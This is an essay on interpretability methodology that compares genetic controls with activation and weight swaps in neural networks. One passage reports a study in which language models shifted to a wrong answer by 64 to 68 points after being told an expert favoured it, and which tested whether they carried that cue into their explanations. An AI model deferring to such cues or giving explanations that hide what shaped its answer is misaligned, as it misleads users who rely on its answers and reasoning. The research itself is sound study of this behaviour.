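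Function vectors also have limits as a positive control. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found that two vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports failed attempts to make function vectors work in Gemma 3 models on prompts without examples. If a new method fails to reproduce a function vector's effect, the cause may therefore be the prompt format or the model.

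The four kinds of evidence can't be ranked so that each includes the ones below it. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) compared function vectors with the logit lens, which feeds an intermediate activation into the model's final output step to see which words it favours. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, the vector worked although the lens could not find the right answer at any layer. The reverse happened in only three. A small non-linear classifier could read the answer in five of the ten cases, so some of the information the lens missed was present in another form. Nadaf reported each vector's accuracy at its best strength and layer, which favours the vectors, but the comparison still shows that a readout can fail where an intervention works.

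### Genetic controls and their network counterparts

Most of the controls that geneticists use in replacement tests have a counterpart in networks:

| Genetic control | Network counterpart | False conclusion it blocks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the host's own gene back by the same route | Reinsert the original part with the same code and any adapter | The donor can't do the job, when the procedure caused the failure | One extra run, or training another adapter |
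| Leave the slot empty | Delete the part and supply nothing | The donor does the job, when the host doesn't need that part | One extra run for each kind of deletion |
| Supply an unrelated gene | Supply a random activation of the same size, or a part with another role | The donor's particular content matters, when almost anything would work | Several runs, and work to match the donors |
| Swap in both directions | Put A in B's place and B in A's | The parts are interchangeable, when only one can replace the other | Twice the swaps and deletions |
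| Use the native locus and normal amount | Use the natural strength, then vary it | The parts match, when success depends on an excess; or they differ, when an excess caused the failure | One run per strength |
| Test other tissues, temperatures and traits | Test other prompts, formats and outputs | The parts match in general, when they match only on one test | New test sets, and runs for each |
| Delete paralogues as well | Delete backups, or hold them at fixed values | The donor restored the behaviour, when a backup did | A search for backups, and a more damaged host |

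These controls require modest effort by the standards of genetics. Quirke's transfer tests took one to two hours on a single graphics processor for each combination of model and question type. Finding suitable donors and backups can take more effort than running the tests.

One control is to swap the original part back in. *RouteVerify* (2026) replaces activations with their own recorded values, which should change nothing. If the output does change, the code is at fault. If a swap uses an adapter, the original part should also be tested with an adapter, because the adapter could cause the failure. The yeast gene HEM4 served as this kind of control when it failed to replace itself under a foreign promoter.

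An empty-slot control, which removes the original part without replacing it, tests whether removal alone restores the function. Geneticists call such a recovery the Lazarus effect, and *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system* (2019) suggests that removing neurons might restore lost control of movement in the same way. Without this control, a researcher could credit the donor with a recovery that came from removing a harmful part.

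**The unrelated donor.** Tai (2026), in *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, used misleading text to make two language models get mathematics problems wrong that they could otherwise solve. Tai then replaced the activation at one layer while the model generated its first token. The table shows the percentage of 100 problems that the models answered correctly with each replacement:

| Replacement | Llama 3 8B, misleading puzzle | Qwen2.5-7B, misleading puzzle | Llama 3 8B, wrong examples |
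|---|---|---|---|
| Activation from the same problem without the misleading text | 45 | 40 | 70 |
| Random activation | 42 | 42 | 52 |
| Zero | 31 | 20 | 52 |
| Correct run, different layer | 50 | 25 | 12 |

With the misleading puzzles, a random activation worked about as well as the right one, so much of the recovery seems to come from interrupting the misdirected calculation rather than from supplying the problem's solution. With the wrong examples, the right activation beat a random one by 18 points, but that result comes from a single set of random activations.

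Whether a control donor counts as unrelated depends on the claim. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) includes a control donor that follows the same rule as the real donor but uses different words. This donor should fail if a head carries particular words and succeed if it carries the rule, so its success is evidence that the head carries the rule.

A random donor can also be too weak a control. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, told language models that an expert favoured a certain wrong answer, which raised the rate of that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. The study then tested whether the models used this cue again when they explained their answers. In one model, a direction that predicted the cue very accurately affected the explanation more than a random direction with similar geometry did. But a direction fitted the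 same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect, so the fitting procedure found an influential direction even when the labels were scrambled. Eftekharizadeh therefore subtracts the effect of such a matched control from the effect of the real intervention.

*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) describes a swap that passed a strict version of this control. In a ten-layer transformer whose answer depended on three input quantities, N, B and D, the swap replaced what the final positions read from one position that holds D. The answer moved towards the donor's when the donor had a different D, but not when it had a different N or B. Across three trained networks, an average of 68% of the answers matched the donor's, with a range of 43% to 81%. This is good evidence that the route between these positions carries D, but it doesn't show that another route could replace it.

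The effect of a swap should be measured in both directions. *Lost but not erased* (2026) trained speech models on German and then switched them abruptly to French. These models later relearned German faster than models with no earlier German training learned it. Exchanging the earliest layers between the two kinds of model reduced this advantage the most. The gap could shrink because the German-trained models became slower, the others became faster, or both, so each model's change matters as well as the gap. The reciprocal hemizygosity test in genetics is a similar two-way comparison.

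A fourth model passed one of Eftekharizadeh's tests, but the real and control interventions had changed its activations by different amounts. This happened even though the two directions had the same length, because the size of the change also depended on the activation. Researchers therefore have to measure the changes that a swap makes.

A claim of shared function should be tested in several contexts and with more than one measure. In the speech models, relearning speed revealed traces of a language that the models had otherwise lost. Eftekharizadeh measured both the probabilities of the next token and the text that the model went on to write. The probabilities register small effects that may never reach the text, because the model picks the most likely token at each step and so can write exactly the same text after a real internal change. Eftekharizadeh fixed the measures before seeing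 the final results, since a researcher who tries enough measures will probably find one that favours the claim.

Conditional co-ablation can help find backups, the parts that take over after a deletion. But Hunter argues in *Understanding redundancy and resilience* that living things achieve redundancy by distributing functions across networks rather than keeping backup systems. If a neural network does the same, it may have no separate backup to remove.

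Researchers can combine several of these controls in one score. Suppose a model scores 10 with its original part, 8 with an empty slot, 9 with the proposed substitute and 8.8 with an unrelated part. The substitute recovers half of the loss, (9 − 8)/(10 − 8), but the unrelated part recovers 40%. Only the 10-percentage-point difference is evidence of a specific match, provided that backups behaved the same way in all four runs.

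### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort claims into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An association is a pattern in what researchers observe, such as finding the same information in two heads. An intervention shows what happens on average when they change something, such as putting one head in another's place. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence at one level doesn't by itself support a claim at the next, so finding the same information in two heads doesn't by itself support the claim that either can replace the other.

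They recommend patching a working activation into a failing run to test sufficiency, and a failing activation into a working run to test necessity. They think full evidence of necessity requires a counterfactual for the particular input, and that most counterfactual claims are hard to verify. This seems too pessimistic for simple deletions, because a researcher can rerun the same network on the same prompt without the part. The harder problem, which they also raise, is deciding what else to hold fixed. Deleting GPT-2 Small's name movers reduces performance only slightly if the backups can respond, and more if they can't.

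### A complementation test for networks

Geneticists can combine two mutants without knowing where either mutation is. The following version for networks is not an established method. Suppose two copies of one trained network have lost the same behaviour through damage in unknown places, and we want to know whether the same part is damaged in both.

At every head and MLP, the combined network runs both copies' versions on the same residual stream and adds the average of their outputs to it. Two intact copies combined this way must behave exactly like the original. A damaged copy combined with an intact one must also work, as an organism does when it carries a recessive mutation in only one copy of a gene. If it doesn't, one good version isn't enough to offset the damaged one, and the test can't proceed.

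The researcher then combines the two damaged copies, which is the trans arrangement. For the cis control, the researcher adds both sets of weight changes to one copy of the original and combines it with an intact copy. If damage silences a part completely, the parts have these strengths:

| | One copy has damage in A, the other in B | Both have damage in A |
|---|---|---|
| Trans | A at ½, B at ½ | A at 0, B at 1 |
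| Cis | A at ½, B at ½ | A at ½, B at 1 |

In the first column, the cis and trans arrangements perform exactly the same calculation, because in both arrangements each part has one working version and one damaged version. This holds even if half strength is too little to restore the behaviour. Any difference between cis and trans therefore shows that at least one part is changed in both copies.

Adding the two outputs without averaging would double the strength of every undamaged part. If each of 24 layers normally enlarges the residual stream by 10%, the stream grows about tenfold. At 20% per layer, it grows about eightyfold, and the original input makes up a much smaller share of the total. Unlike a diploid cell, which normally works with two copies of each gene, the network learned its task with one copy of each part.

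Averaging the weights isn't like being diploid either, because it produces one new part and not two parts working side by side. Suppose a part multiplies its input by $u$ and then by $v$, and the intact part has $u = v = 2$:

| Weights in the two copies | Outputs for input 1 | Average of the outputs | Output with averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) and (2, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 2) and (−2, −2) | 4 and 4 | 4 | 0 |

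In the first row, averaging the weights of two broken parts creates one that partly works, which would look like complementation. In the second row, averaging destroys the function even though both parts work. Two slightly damaged copies of one network are unlikely to differ as much as the parts in the second row, but separately trained networks may.

Because the layers run in a fixed order, researchers could also join the early layers of one copy to the late layers of the other. If the first copy is damaged in layer 15 and the second in layer 6, a network with layers 1–10 from the first and the rest from the second contains no damage. Changing the layer at which the copies are joined would help locate the faults. This corresponds to the exchange of DNA between Benzer's viruses rather than to complementation, where both damaged versions remain present.

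This test suits damage that affects only a few parts. Ordinary fine-tuning is a poor source of mutants because it usually changes weights throughout the network. Nearly every part then has changes in both copies, so a difference between cis and trans no longer identifies a shared fault.

### What researchers have combined so far

No published experiment seems to run this whole test, but several come close. In some, researchers put intact parts into a network that lacks an ability, much as Fanconi anaemia researchers put healthy DNA into patients' cells. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) trained models to lose certain knowledge, then restored the original MLP weights layer by layer to see how much of it returned.

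Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, copied the weights of single heads and neurons from a model trained to follow instructions into the base model it came from. Their score for a part $c$ is the share of the gap that its weights close:

$$E(c) = \frac{F(\text{base with } c \text{ replaced}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{trained}) - F(\text{base})},$$

which they average over inputs. $F$ measures how closely an internal activation points in a direction associated with following instructions. A high score therefore shows that the weights help restore this internal state, which is not quite the same as restoring the behaviour.

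Other researchers have averaged the weights of a specialised model with those of its intact base. According to *Model Merging* (2026), this has restored the ability to follow instructions in models fine-tuned for robotics and for animal sounds. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), however, merging a coding model with its base did not reduce forgetting, perhaps because their weights had drifted too far apart. Losses in networks are therefore not reliably recessive, since averaging in the intact weights does not always restore the lost ability.

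The closest experiment to a cross between two mutants gave the opposite of complementation. In *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (2025), researchers made one image model forget ships and another forget aeroplanes, then merged them. Each model still had the ability the other had lost, but the merged model had lost both. This shows that one good copy may not be enough when researchers combine weights. The experiment didn't test whether the two models' faults were in the same part, because the models had lost different abilities.

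*Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) offers a likely reason. Averaging models preserved the knowledge they shared, but knowledge unique to one model deteriorated quickly. A complementation test depends on the knowledge that only one copy has.

### Where the analogy breaks

Networks are easier to test than organisms. Researchers can copy a network exactly, change one part, run both versions on thousands of identical inputs and record every internal value. Unlike strains in the yeast deletion library, the copies don't accumulate accidental mutations. Repeating a test on more inputs also takes far less work than breeding more organisms.

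The units are harder to justify in a network than in genetics. Benzer derived his cistrons from his results, using mutations that failed to complement each other to mark the boundaries of each unit. In a network, the researcher chooses heads, MLPs or layers in advance, and that choice can decide the outcome. Suppose one copy has a broken attention block and the other a broken MLP in the same layer, and the MLP needs the attention block's output. If the researcher runs the two whole layers separately and averages their results, neither MLP makes its normal contribution. If the researcher averages the attention outputs first, the working MLP receives half of its normal signal and may recover. Geneticists rarely have to choose where to combine the products of two gene copies, because those products can usually mix throughout the cell.

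A head may also take part in several behaviours, and one behaviour may depend on many heads. Genes can have several functions too, as gld-1 does in the worm, but researchers can identify a gene's sequence and product independently of any one function. A head has clear boundaries in the network's code, but it may not be a natural unit of the network's computation.

Similarity also has different causes in genes and in networks. Two genes with similar sequences usually descend from one ancestral gene, so researchers have reason to expect related functions before they try a swap. Lee and Nurse relied partly on such similarity to identify the human counterpart of cdc2. Two similar attention heads in one network usually started with different random weights. They may have become alike because they learned similar functions during training, or because many different tasks produce the same attention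 pattern.
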